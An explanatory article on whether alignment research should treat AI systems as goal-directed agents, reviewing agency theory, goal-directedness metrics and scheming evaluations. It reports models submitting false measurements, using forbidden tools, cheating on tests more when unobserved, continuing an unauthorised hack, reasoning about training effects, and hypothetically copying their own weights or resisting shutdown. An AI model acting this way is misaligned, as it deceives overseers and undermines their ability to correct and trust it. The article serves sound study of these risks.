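# Should alignment research assume that AI systems are agents with goals? The case for studying risks without AI agency

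## What does alignment research assume about agents and goals?

AI alignment is research that tries to make AI systems act as their designers or users intend or, more broadly, in line with human values. The field developed in the 2000s and 2010s out of concern about machines more capable than people, and the large AI companies now have alignment teams. Alignment researchers often treat an advanced AI system as an agent, meaning something that pursues goals, and see the main danger as an agent pursuing a goal nobody meant it to have. Critics think this approach leads researchers to overlook other ways AI could do grave harm, while defenders think it directs attention to the harm that matters most.

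The word "intend" can mean several things. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, repeats the philosopher Iason Gabriel's point that a system might follow a person's instructions, intentions, preferences, interests or values, and that these can conflict. A borrower who asks for the largest loan on offer, for example, may be giving an instruction that is against their own interests. A glossary in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes alignment as creating or modifying AI to meet intended behaviour, goals and values, and adds that the current emphasis tends to be on behaviour. Engineers can shape the behaviour of a system that has no goals at all, so alignment in this sense does not assume an agent, although the usual account of what goes wrong does.

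### One loan system, described three ways

Suppose a bank uses an AI system to decide on loans, and after a year many people are worse off than they should be.

The system might be a tool, meaning an AI system that returns an answer or performs a bounded task when asked and doesn't pursue anything beyond that. It reads a loan application, returns the probability that the applicant will repay, and stops. Suppose a software error makes the form report self-employed applicants' monthly income as their annual income. The model scores them as though they earned a twelfth of what they do, and loan officers turn them away. Nothing in the system works against a repair, so once an engineer finds the error, the scores are correct again the same day.

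Or the system might be an agent, which uses a model of the world to choose actions to bring about certain outcomes. Suppose the bank has told it to minimize defaults within twelve months of each loan, and lets it set terms, write to borrowers and reschedule debts. Defaults within twelve months are a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the bank wants, which is for people to repay their loans. The system offers struggling borrowers a payment holiday in month eleven, which pushes the defaults past the twelve-month mark, so the record looks excellent while the debts grow. This problem is harder to fix, because if the auditors start counting payment holidays as defaults, a capable enough agent with the same target has reason to find another arrangement that the new rule misses.

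In the last description, the system's scores are accurate and its target is well chosen, but most lenders in the region have bought the same model or a similar one. When a large local employer closes, they all tighten credit in the same week. Small firms that could have survived the closure lose their overdrafts, some of them fail, and their defaults affect the next month's scores. An applicant refused by one bank can't find another that would decide differently. Engineers at any one bank can't fix this by working on that bank's model.

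The agent differs from the tool in goal-directedness, the degree to which an outcome that a system steers towards explains and predicts its behaviour. The scoring tool's output can be predicted from the form and the formula, and adding a goal doesn't improve the prediction. Knowing the rescheduling agent's target helps a great deal, because it also lets us predict responses that nobody programmed. Everyday industry usage is looser. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* defines an "AI agent" as an AI that can make plans to achieve goals, carry out tasks of many uncertain steps and interact with its environment, with little or no human oversight. This definition describes what a product can do and leaves open whether it has any goal that outlasts the task.

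*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a research plan from Google DeepMind, has a name for each of the three cases. The income error is a mistake, meaning that the system causes harm without knowing that its outputs will do so. The payment holidays are misalignment, in which the system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent. "Knowingly" has a very broad sense here, which includes acting as if by instinct on biases absorbed in training. The credit squeeze is a structural risk, meaning that changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have been enough to prevent the harm. The plan gives "the AI is an adversary" as the main driver only for misalignment.

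### From Wiener's machine to the utility maximiser

The agent picture has a long history and was broader at first than it later became. Norbert Wiener was the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Wiener (1960), *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, began as a lecture in December 1959 and was printed in *Science* the following May. It disputed the belief that nothing can come out of a machine except what people have put in. Draughts programs that learned from past games could already beat their programmers after ten to twenty hours of practice. Machines also work faster than people, so an operator may understand what a machine is doing too late to stop it. Wiener concluded that where people cannot interfere in time, they must make sure beforehand that the machine's purpose is "the purpose which we really desire"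 and not just something similar. Großmann traces modern alignment back to that warning.

Some of Wiener's examples fit an agent reasonably well. A learning machine that prepares for war by playing war games with the wrong scoring rule might win on points at the cost of national survival. His bottle factory, however, has no plan and puts up no resistance. It runs on a program for maximum productivity, and the owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsalable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. The harm comes entirely from a fixed instruction, high speed and late information.

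Half a century later, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to improve themselves, protect themselves and acquire resources unless their designers explicitly counteract these tendencies. His argument starts by defining an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish some goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it, whether it consists of neural networks, theorem provers or anything else (*AGI-08 Talk*, given in March 2008; Omohundro, 2009). Under this definition, even a chess-playing robot would resist being switched off if it were powerful enough, because it can't win games while it is off.

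To make "goal" precise, Omohundro borrowed from economics. A utility function *U* gives each outcome a number for how desirable it is, and a rational agent picks the action *a* with the highest expected utility, the average over possible outcomes *o*, each weighted by its probability:

$$EU(a) = \sum_o P(o \mid a)\, U(o)$$

Suppose a repaid loan is worth 10 to the bank, a default costs it 100 and a refusal counts as 0. At a 95 per cent chance of repayment, lending has an expected utility of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5, so the maximiser lends. At 90 per cent the expected utility is −1, so it refuses. Omohundro expects advanced systems to behave this way because of a theorem, going back to John von Neumann, that an agent must act as if it maximised expected utility or else others can exploit it. The simplest failure is a circular preference. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York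 to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will keep travelling between them, spending time and fuel without ever ending up better off by their own standards.

The scoring tool could also calculate the loan sum and still be a tool. The formula describes a worrying agent only when *a* ranges over everything the system might do, including to its auditors or its off switch, and *o* ranges over consequences far into the future.

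Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, gave the picture its best-known form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He took intelligence to mean roughly instrumental rationality, or skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. He defended the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence, in this sense, could in principle go with more or less any final goal. A brilliant machine might, for example, care only about counting the grains of sand on a beach. A companion thesis, instrumental convergence, holds that agents with very different goals have reason to seek many of the same means. Bostrom credited Omohundro with pioneering this idea but disliked the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological urge, when an agent may only be calculating what serves its goals.

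Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument to a wide public. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, who tests the argument using decision theory, quotes the book's claim that "the default outcome of the creation of machine superintelligence is existential catastrophe", meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The book also considers other designs. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading group's summary of part of its tenth chapter, lists oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools as forms that a strong AI might take, and says that an oracle, which only answers questions, could be a tool without agency. But these are options for a designer to weigh, and once intelligence is defined as skill at reaching ends, a very intelligent system without ends of its own seems unusual.

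In *AI safety without goal-directed behavior* (2019), Rohin Shah, later first author on the DeepMind plan, recalled repeatedly encountering the assumption in writing on AI risk that any superintelligent agent must be maximising some utility function over the long-term future. Writers often left this assumption unstated but drew inferences that held only if it was true, which made it hard for readers to notice and question. The assumption also shaped Shah's own research. If the problem is to give the AI the right utility function, the natural work is to infer people's values from their flawed behaviour, and Shah spent time on that before losing confidence in it.

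This is one researcher's account of his own reading, plus a guess that others had the same experience, not a survey. It doesn't fit Omohundro or Bostrom very well, since both state their definitions explicitly. It better fits later writers, who repeated their conclusions without the definitions.

### Three objections and a defence

Critics of the agent picture make three different complaints, and they often run them together.

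One objection is that future AI systems, even very capable ones, need not have goals. Shah held that a superintelligent system could select its actions without searching for those that best serve some objective, and mentioned Eric Drexler's proposal for a collection of bounded AI services, rather than a single agent, as one alternative. Shah still thought goal-directed systems were quite likely by default, for economic reasons, and denied only that they were inevitable.

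The scope objection is compatible with AI systems having goals. It holds that grave harm may also arise in other ways, so perfectly aligning every system would still leave people exposed. Großmann argues that harm can arise at several levels. Aligned systems can form a harmful collective, and a well-behaved collective can still do damage when it interacts with human institutions and changing incentives. This argument does not require denying that agents misbehave, and Großmann opens with a 2026 case in which OpenAI's agents continued hacking the company Hugging Face after recognising that the hack was outside what their operators intended.

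The framing objection concerns responsibility. *The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026) finds that the safety frameworks AI companies write for their own models, and the laws that build on them, tend to treat the model as the author of its failures. California's law on frontier AI, for instance, counts it as a critical safety incident when a model, outside testing, uses deception to subvert its developer's controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Singhal traces a model's judgement to the people who produced the training data, those who ranked the model's answers, those who wrote its guiding principles and those who set the thresholds for testing it. On this view, a model that "goes rogue" has crossed a line that people set, in a situation they failed to foresee, and the word "rogue" draws attention away from them.

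This is persuasive about who should answer for the harm, but much less informative about what the model will do next. Singhal accepts that a model may be a causal actor, even an autonomous one, and a goal that many people helped shape can direct a system as strongly as any other. The framing objection could therefore be right even if every powerful AI were an agent and agents caused every catastrophe. Similarly, the credit squeeze in the loan market is just as bad if prediction fails and agents are everywhere.

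Defenders of the agent picture can grant much of this. Their strongest argument, in brief, is that companies are building agents on purpose, because a system that can carry out a long task by itself is worth more than one that waits for the next question. Unlike a faulty tool, a capable agent with the wrong goal has reason to hide the fault and resist the fix, so the usual process of noticing and correcting harm may fail where the stakes are highest, perhaps permanently. They conclude that a field with limited people and time should work on this problem first. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) defends the central claim, that misaligned AI agents with general intelligence would pose catastrophic risks.

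Shah and colleagues apply similar reasoning when they decide what to leave out. They set mistakes aside because, with no adversary present, testing and other standard safety engineering should keep severe harm very unlikely. They set structural risks aside for a different reason. They say these are a much bigger category, and that each risk often needs its own remedy, as well as new norms or institutions that an AI developer is badly placed to supply. This leaves structural risks to others, but doesn't establish whether anyone is working on them.

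### Non-agentic AI, non-agentic risk and misuse

The terms "non-agentic AI" and "non-agentic risk" are often confused, but the first describes a system and the second describes the cause of a possible harm. Non-agentic AI is an AI system whose designers intend it to have no goals of its own. Non-agentic risk is possible harm that can be explained without mentioning any goal of the AI's own. Agentic risk is possible harm caused by an AI system pursuing a goal nobody intended it to have.

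An AI agent can pose a non-agentic risk. Shah and colleagues illustrate a mistake with an agent that runs a power grid. It does not know that a transmission line needs maintenance, so it overloads the line and causes a blackout. The risk is non-agentic because the agent's ignorance explains the blackout, and a hidden aim would add nothing to the explanation. Building only non-agentic AI would therefore remove agentic risk, if the designers succeeded, but it would not prevent the income error or the credit squeeze. It also follows that even plentiful evidence of companies building agents cannot show that the gravest risks are agentic.

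*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that people can lose control without any AI gaining it, if AI causes enough disruption. So even the phrase "loss of control", which usually suggests a machine that has seized control, does not necessarily assume that AI systems are agents with goals.

Misuse is harm that a person intends and uses AI to bring about. A fraudster might use the bank's scoring tool to work out which false incomes get a loan approved, or might order an agent to file a thousand such applications. Researchers usually count misuse separately from the non-agentic risks, even though neither case requires the AI to have a goal of its own, because the explanation involves a person's ill will and the remedies differ. Shah and colleagues, for example, answer misuse with security, monitoring and limits on who can access dangerous capabilities. Alignment does not eliminate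 misuse, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. Real cases can also combine misuse with misalignment. Shah and colleagues imagine a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help it copy its own weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, out of the company's computers. Explaining that case requires both the system's goal and the accomplice's intention.

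## Do present-day AI systems have goals, and how can anyone tell?

To tell an agentic risk from a non-agentic one, an investigator has to know whether the AI system was pursuing a goal and, if so, which one. This was easy with the bank's rescheduling agent, because the bank had written the target down. It is harder with the language models inside most current AI agents. A company trains such a model to predict text, then trains it further on answers that people or automatic graders have scored. Nobody knows in advance what goals the resulting model will pursue, if any. Researchers have proposed several ways to find out, and their results depend a good deal on what they count as a goal.

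### Two accounts of what a goal is

One account treats a goal as something inside the system. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) starts from the standard theory of agency in philosophy, which defines agency as the capacity for intentional action, or action that mental states such as goals can explain. Realists about goals take this literally and look for an internal state that functions as a desire, another that functions as a belief, and a process by which the two together produce the action. Neither state has to be conscious. In the rescheduling agent, the desire would be whatever state represents defaults as something to reduce, and the belief would be an estimate that a payment holiday postpones them. If an engineer changed only the estimate, the agent should choose a different action for the same goal.

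The philosopher Daniel Dennett offered a less demanding account, in which we may credit a system with goals whenever doing so helps us predict its behaviour. For example, someone playing against a chess computer can predict its moves much better by assuming that it wants to win than by tracing currents through its chips.

The predictive and realist accounts usually agree, but not always. If a program looked up every situation in a gigantic table to find the best reply, treating it as if it had a goal would predict its behaviour perfectly, yet a realist would find nothing in it that works like a desire. The opposite case is more worrying for safety. A system might have an internal goal that it hardly ever gets the chance to act on, and then its past behaviour would be easy to predict without mentioning the goal. A defender of the predictive account can fairly reply that a good prediction must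 also cover situations that haven't come up yet, but somebody still has to think of those situations and test them.

A goal does little harm if the system can't act on it. *The Scientist AI*, a 2026 paper by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues at LawZero, therefore defines agency by three properties, each a matter of degree: affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence. (The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero to develop AI without goals of its own.) Affordances are the actions open to a system. A weighing scale can only display a weight, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. Goal-directedness is the capacity to prefer one outcome in the world to another, all else being equal. Intelligence covers learning, memory and reasoning. A system is agentic to the extent that it has all three, so taking away any one should remove much of the danger.

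Their test for goal-directedness is stricter than it looks. An image classifier that learns only to match the frequencies in its data has no preference, but it would have one if its designer made errors on one class count double. A hospital might do this to miss fewer tumours, and the program would still be far from being an agent because it can only label images.

A language model that only reproduces the statistics of human text isn't goal-directed on LawZero's account. It can easily become so through instruction training, reinforcement learning (training that rewards some outcomes over others) or scaffolding, the ordinary software around a model that lets it call tools and act in repeated steps. Fornasiere and colleagues note that even plain text prediction can look like the pursuit of a goal, because people write with purposes and the model imitates them. On the predictive account, an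 imitated goal is real for as long as the imitation lasts. A realist would want to know more about what produces the imitation before calling the goal real.

### A mouse, some cheese and a number

The three pillars don't give an evaluator a way to measure how goal-directed a system is. MacDermott and colleagues built a measure from Dennett's idea and called it maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. In their running example, a mouse is in the middle of a small grid, with a piece of cheese equally likely to be on its left or its right. The mouse sees where the cheese is and moves one way. If it moves towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, how strong is the evidence that it is after the cheese?

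The calculation starts from a guess at the goal, written as a utility function *U*: +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The next step is to work out how a mouse with that goal would behave. A perfect mouse would never miss, but a mouse can want cheese and still be clumsy. The method therefore produces a whole family of predictions, one for each level of success, and makes each of them as random as that level of success allows. (Entropy is a measure of randomness, hence the name.) For a single decision, the family looks like this:

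$$\pi_\beta(d \mid s) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, E[U \mid d, s]\big)}{\sum_{d'} \exp\big(\beta\, E[U \mid d', s]\big)}$$

Here *s* is what the mouse sees, *d* is its move, and *β* sets how reliably it picks the better move. At *β* = 0 it moves at random, and as *β* grows it stops making mistakes. The last step finds the *β* that best predicts the mouse's actual behaviour *π*, and subtracts the score that blind guessing among the *n* possible moves would get:

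$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_\beta \; E_\pi\!\left[\log \pi_\beta(d \mid s) - \log \tfrac{1}{n}\right]$$

For the 80 per cent mouse, the best *β* is about 0.69, which predicts a move towards the cheese with probability 0.8. The average log-probability of its moves is then 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Blind guessing gives ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always reaches the cheese has an MEG of 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two moves, and a mouse that moves at random has an MEG of zero. When a task involves several decisions, their contributions add up, so a longer task can provide more evidence.

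A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also gets a MEG score of 0.69, because MEG measures how unlikely the pattern is to be an accident. A mouse that always turns left scores zero for the goal of reaching the cheese but 0.69 for the goal of being on the left, so the result depends heavily on which outcomes the evaluator thought to include. If nobody has a good guess at the goal, the evaluator can search a class of utility functions and keep the one that best predicts the behavior.

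MacDermott and colleagues tested both versions of MEG on simple programs in a 4-by-10 grid with a cliff along one edge and a wind that sometimes blew the program towards it. As they made the programs' moves more random, MEG fell towards zero. When they made the goal easier to reach by enlarging it from one square to four, the evidence for that goal weakened, because many programs without that goal would also have reached it. The search over unknown goals still gave a high number, because a program that heads for the nearest goal square behaves much like one whose goal is that particular square.

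Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) is difficult to measure in a large language model. The evaluator must be able to run many alternative policies in the same environment, and the computation may be intractable when the environment is complicated. The result also depends heavily on which outcomes the evaluator chooses. Any system that behaves deterministically is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions, so measuring a chatbot against the text it writes would reveal almost nothing. MEG can also be misleadingly low if the evaluator leaves out the outcome that the system really steers towards. MacDermott and colleagues warn that two nearly identical policies can receive very different scores if one early move takes them into different parts of the environment. A high MEG for a current model would therefore be informative about the tested conditions, but a low one wouldn't rule out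 much.

### Do models try their best?

Ability is a further complication. A weak chess player may want very badly to win, and a strong one may be bored. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, objected that earlier measures, MEG included, mixed up the two. They defined goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its available resources and capabilities for a given goal. In symbols,

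$$GD = \frac{E[R_\pi] - E[R_{\pi_0}]}{\max E[R_{\pi_c}] - E[R_{\pi_0}]}$$

where $R_\pi$ is what the model achieved, $R_{\pi_0}$ is what random actions would achieve, and $\max E[R_{\pi_c}]$ is the best result the model could expect if it made full use of the ability *c* that it has.

They tested this with toy blocks, described in text, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. In one task the model had to build the highest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure any block as often as it liked, but each reading had a random error of about 10 per cent. Suppose two randomly chosen blocks would make a tower averaging 15 centimetres, and the model measures well enough to reach 17. If its towers actually averaged 16.5, its goal-directedness would be (16.5 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.75.

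The researchers estimated what each model could have done from separate, smaller tests. They asked it to find the height of one block, recorded its errors, and simulated 10,000 times how high a tower it would build with errors of that size. In other tasks, the models first planned and then built two towers as equal in height as possible. Any move had a 20 per cent chance of going wrong, and there was a 20 per cent chance that an unrelated passage from Wikipedia would interrupt the work. In March and April 2025, eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each did every task and subtask 30 times with three, four and five blocks.

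Most of the models fell short of what they could do. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was only the first step of a task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and went ahead without them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. The models ranked in roughly the same order from task to task, which suggests that the metric captures a fairly stable trait. Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when told to "really go for it", though still not as good as its abilities allowed, and worse ones when told that its answer didn't matter.

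A low score for goal-directedness could mean that a model has no real goal or that it has a competing one. Everitt and colleagues measured only how far models pursued the goal in the prompt. Developers also train models to be brief and to finish in reasonable time, and a model that balances those aims against building a perfect tower would score just as low. The method also assumes that the model uses its full ability on the small tests. If it uses less than its full ability there too, the method underestimates that ability and overestimates its goal-directedness.

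The results are about models from early 2025 without scaffolding. The researchers also tried reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, but these often made up the environment's replies, which spoiled the test. The method could still be useful with current models on harder tasks, because a model that stacks five blocks perfectly will score close to 1 however little effort it needed.

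### Looking inside a model

Behavioural tests can't distinguish a model that pursues its goal badly from one that has the wrong picture of its surroundings. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two by extracting that picture from inside the model. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model whose weights anyone can download, move through grids to a marked square. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 and from open floors to mazes. The model saw the whole grid as text and chose one step at a time, over ten runs on each of 300 grids.

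Judged on behaviour alone, the model looked like a reasonably competent navigator. About 97 per cent of its steps were optimal on the smallest grids and 79 per cent on the largest. Rotating or mirroring a grid made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key every time. When there was no door, it still picked up a key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wasted steps in that setting went towards the key. The researchers suspect that it had learned to associate keys with progress by training on texts about games. If so, training gave the model a tendency that didn't come from the prompt, and whether that tendency counts as a goal depends on how one defines a goal.

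In the second half of the study, the researchers used probes, small classifiers trained to recover information from the model's internal activations, to identify what was in each cell of the grid. The probes got about 70 per cent of cells right and located the model and the goal to within two steps on average, although they often missed walls. The researchers then worked out the best moves on the imprecise map the probes recovered and compared them with the model's moves. On average, 82.5 per cent of the model's steps were optimal on this map. Of the steps that were wrong on the real grid, 58 per cent were right on the recovered map.

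On this reading, more than half the mistakes came from an inaccurate map rather than weak pursuit of the goal. A researcher would naturally want a baseline before accepting this, because on an open floor two of the four directions often count as optimal, so some wrong steps would be consistent with an inaccurate map by chance.

Probes come closer than any behavioural test to providing the evidence a realist wants, but they have provided only half of it. They found a map with the goal marked on it, which resembles a belief, but the nearest thing to an intention was a trace of upcoming moves. A probe predicted the model's next move correctly 41.5 per cent of the time from activations recorded just before the model started reasoning, and 66.5 per cent of the time from those recorded after it had finished, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. It is also uncertain whether the model uses the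 information that the probes recover. When Arghal and colleagues altered activations in a single layer, the model's choices didn't change; they had to alter every layer at once. Outside researchers also can't use probes on the strongest commercial models unless the developers give them access to the models' internals.

### The hot mess study

The measures so far ask how strongly a system pursues some goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked at failures instead. When a model does the wrong thing, does it do the same wrong thing every time, as a system with the wrong goal might, or something different on each attempt? They borrowed a standard tool from statistics, which splits error into two parts:

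$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}, \qquad \text{incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}$$

Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the right one, and variance is the scatter of its answers around their average. Suppose three coding agents each attempt a job many times, and every attempt is checked by ten automatic tests, each scored 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.

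| Agent | Results over many attempts | Error | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Always fails the same two tests | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| B | Passes each test 80% of the time | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| C | Passes each test 98% of the time | 0.02 | 0.0004 | 0.0196 | 0.98 |

Agents A and B fail equally often but in different ways. Agent C fails far less often than either, and nearly all of its small error is variance.

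The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from summer 2025 or earlier. They answered multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repaired real software, and responded to questions about AI safety, such as whether they would accept being disconnected. The researchers usually collected at least 30 attempts at each question.

Their most robust finding is that incoherence rises with the length of a model's reasoning or the number of actions it takes, which held for every model and task they measured. Harder questions also call for longer reasoning, so they split the attempts at each question at the median length and compared the two halves. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones but noticeably more incoherent. A larger reasoning budget slightly reduced incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers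 helped more, as statistical theory predicts, but an agent can't do this with actions it can't undo, such as sending an email.

Model size had no such consistent effect. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions but slightly less coherent on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that descends step by step to the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models got larger, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. The paper also includes an earlier survey in which five scientists ranked 60 animals, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

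Hägele and colleagues concluded from this that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of goals nobody trained for. Their example is an AI that intends to run a nuclear plant, gets distracted by French poetry and lets the plant melt down. They made a large exception for models that developers train on the wrong target. Better models will pursue that target more consistently, so research on badly chosen targets becomes more important. The bank's rescheduling agent falls under this exception.

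### What does "coherence" mean?

The paper drew sharp criticism, much of it about the word "incoherent." The word ordinarily describes an agent that is muddled and ineffective, but by the paper's measure agent C is the most incoherent of the three, even though anyone would hire it over the other two. By the same measure, a broken program that gives the same wrong answer to everything is perfectly coherent. Critics argued that a very capable system could make few errors, mostly random ones, and still pursue an unwanted goal effectively.

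A member of the team agreed that the term had caused confusion. The study had examined only whether errors are consistent across separate attempts, not how few errors a model makes or whether the errors within one attempt are consistent with one another. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence", and the revised blog post is more cautious about what the results imply. The team still held to its main claim. One member replied that companies work hard to reduce total error but do not specifically try to control how it divides into bias and variance. The member also argued that measured trends are a better guide to much stronger systems than thought experiments.

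Critics also thought the original account of model size was selective. In Google's Gemma 3 family, incoherence fell with size in four of five groups of questions and rose only slightly in the hardest. The team replied that incoherence clearly rose with size in two of their three settings, but those were the survey and the imitation task, neither of which involved a language model doing ordinary work. The revised blog post calls the relationship between size and incoherence "inconsistent", which seems right.

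The finding on longer reasoning holds up better. Some readers dismissed it as trivial because harder tasks produce more mistakes, but an agent that fails a hard test on every attempt has an incoherence of zero. A more careful objection accepts the comparison within each question but doubts the explanation. For many questions, a short argument can plausibly support only one or two answers, while a long one can lead to almost any answer. The scatter would then come from the question rather than from a change in the model as it thinks. If so, longer reasoning is still associated with less consistent failure, but the experiment doesn't show that longer reasoning is the cause.

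A more basic problem is that bias and goals are different things. The bank's scoring tool misreads every self-employed applicant's income in the same way, so its error is all bias, but it has no goal. A system with a hidden goal might answer every science question honestly and show its goal only when it had something to gain. The team pointed out that such a system would count as biased, because it would keep producing an outcome nobody wanted. That is true in principle, but the bias would appear only in a test that gave the system an opportunity to pursue its goal. The study is decent evidence about how 2025 models failed at long tasks with a known right answer, but much weaker evidence about what goals a newer model has, if any.

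### Reading goals into transcripts

Other researchers study scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that developers didn't intend, by placing a model in a staged situation where deception would be useful and observing what it does. *Lessons from a Chimp*, a 2025 paper by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, criticised this work and compared it with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language, in which researchers relied on striking anecdotes and too readily saw human traits in the animals. Recordings of one chimpanzee, Nim, later showed that he was often copying signs his trainers had just made. Similarly, a model told to pursue a goal no matter what may act ruthlessly only because it is following instructions.

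Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* gives this criticism some support. The company, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, found that GPT-5 sometimes submitted false measurements to auditors or broke an explicit promise not to use a forbidden tool. It also found that goals in the system prompt, the standing instructions a deployer writes, significantly influenced how deceptively the model behaved. This weakens the case that the model has a goal of its own, but it is less reassuring about safety, because real customers can also write forceful prompts.

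More recent evidence avoids part of the problem. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026), two researchers at Apollo, report that GLM-5.3, a Chinese language model, occasionally reasoned about how its actions might shape future models. For instance, it considered that a bad action could be reinforced in training and make similar actions more likely later. They noticed this while reviewing routine tests. They hadn't tried to elicit it, and the test environments mentioned neither training nor future models. They call it update-aware reasoning, and it worries them because a model with bad goals would need the same skill to behave well during training, keep its goals intact and act on them afterwards.

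This is harder to attribute to the prompt, and it concerns consequences beyond the task, which none of the block or grid experiments could have detected. It still falls short of showing that GLM-5.3 has lasting goals. The model seemed to think it was protecting what its developers wanted, and Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the habit grew out of elaborate reasoning about how to earn reward during reinforcement learning. OpenAI has reported similar reasoning in an internal model. In some cases that model asked for its output to be left out of training, and in others it considered what training might reinforce and carried on anyway. On the predictive account, such reasoning matters only if it helps forecast what the model does, and the cases where the model carried on anyway suggest that the reasoning doesn't always help.

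Transcripts can also become too convoluted to interpret. OpenAI found that after heavy reinforcement learning, some of a model's reasoning about its tests was so elaborate that researchers struggled to answer simple questions, such as whether the model thought it was in training.

Newer models may also behave differently when they know they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a task with a tempting way to cheat, and the model cheated in 34 per cent of runs. Adding one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour reduced this to 7 per cent. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57 to 53 per cent. The experiment took a couple of days and used a single task, and its author calls it tentative. If the result holds more widely,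 it is a problem for every behavioural measure of goals, because a low rate of bad behaviour could reflect the model's aims or only its awareness of the test. Højmark and Newman want evaluators to look for update-aware reasoning throughout training as well as in the finished model, and urge developers who find it to say so publicly.

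## Must a very capable AI system pursue goals?

Tests on present-day models can't settle what much stronger ones will be like. Early writers on AI risk had no such models to test, and relied instead on an argument from rationality. They reasoned that a highly capable system, whatever its design, will act as if it maximised a utility function, because any other way of choosing leads to needless losses. If that is right, capability alone is enough reason to expect a system to have goals, and it hardly matters how people train it or what they want it for.

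### A buyer that goes in circles

Suppose a courier firm lets an AI system choose one of three vans. The system ranks the vans on cost, range and load. When comparing any two vans, it prefers the one that ranks higher on at least two of the three criteria.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | A | B | C |
| Range | B | C | A |
| Load | C | A | B |

Van A beats B on cost and load, B beats C on cost and range, and C beats A on range and load. The system therefore prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a circle like the traveller's preferences among Memphis, New York and Chicago. The firm starts with van A. A dealer offers to replace it with C for $1, and the system accepts. It then accepts B in place of C for another $1, and A in place of B for a third. After three swaps the firm has its original van and is $3 poorer. The dealer can then repeat the swaps, in what philosophers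 call a money pump.

A buyer that knew the dealer's whole plan could escape the pump by stopping at C after the first swap. It would see that accepting B leads to A with $3 gone, and it prefers C to A. Gustafsson (2022) grants this in *Money-Pump Arguments* but describes another pump that foresight doesn't stop. In a version for the courier firm, the dealer first asks for $1 to go away and let the firm keep van A. If the system refuses, the dealer will offer a free swap to B, and if it refuses that too, a free swap to C.

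The system reasons backwards from the last offer, where it would take van C over van A. The middle offer is therefore a choice between van B and C, and it would take B. The first offer is then a choice between B and paying $1 to keep A, so the system pays if it prefers A to B by more than a dollar. It could have kept A for nothing by refusing all three offers, but it correctly predicts that it would accept a later one.

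### From circles to utility functions

An agent without circular preferences can rank outcomes, but a ranking is much less than a utility function. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early AI alignment researcher, extended the reasoning to quantities. Suppose a hospital administrator wants only to save as many lives as possible on a fixed budget. If the administrator pays $1 million for a liver transplant that saves one life and turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that saves three, moving the money would save more people. An administrator who has made every such improvement must act as if a life had a consistent price, even without thinking of one. Yudkowsky applied the same reasoning to everything an agent values, with utilities in place of prices.

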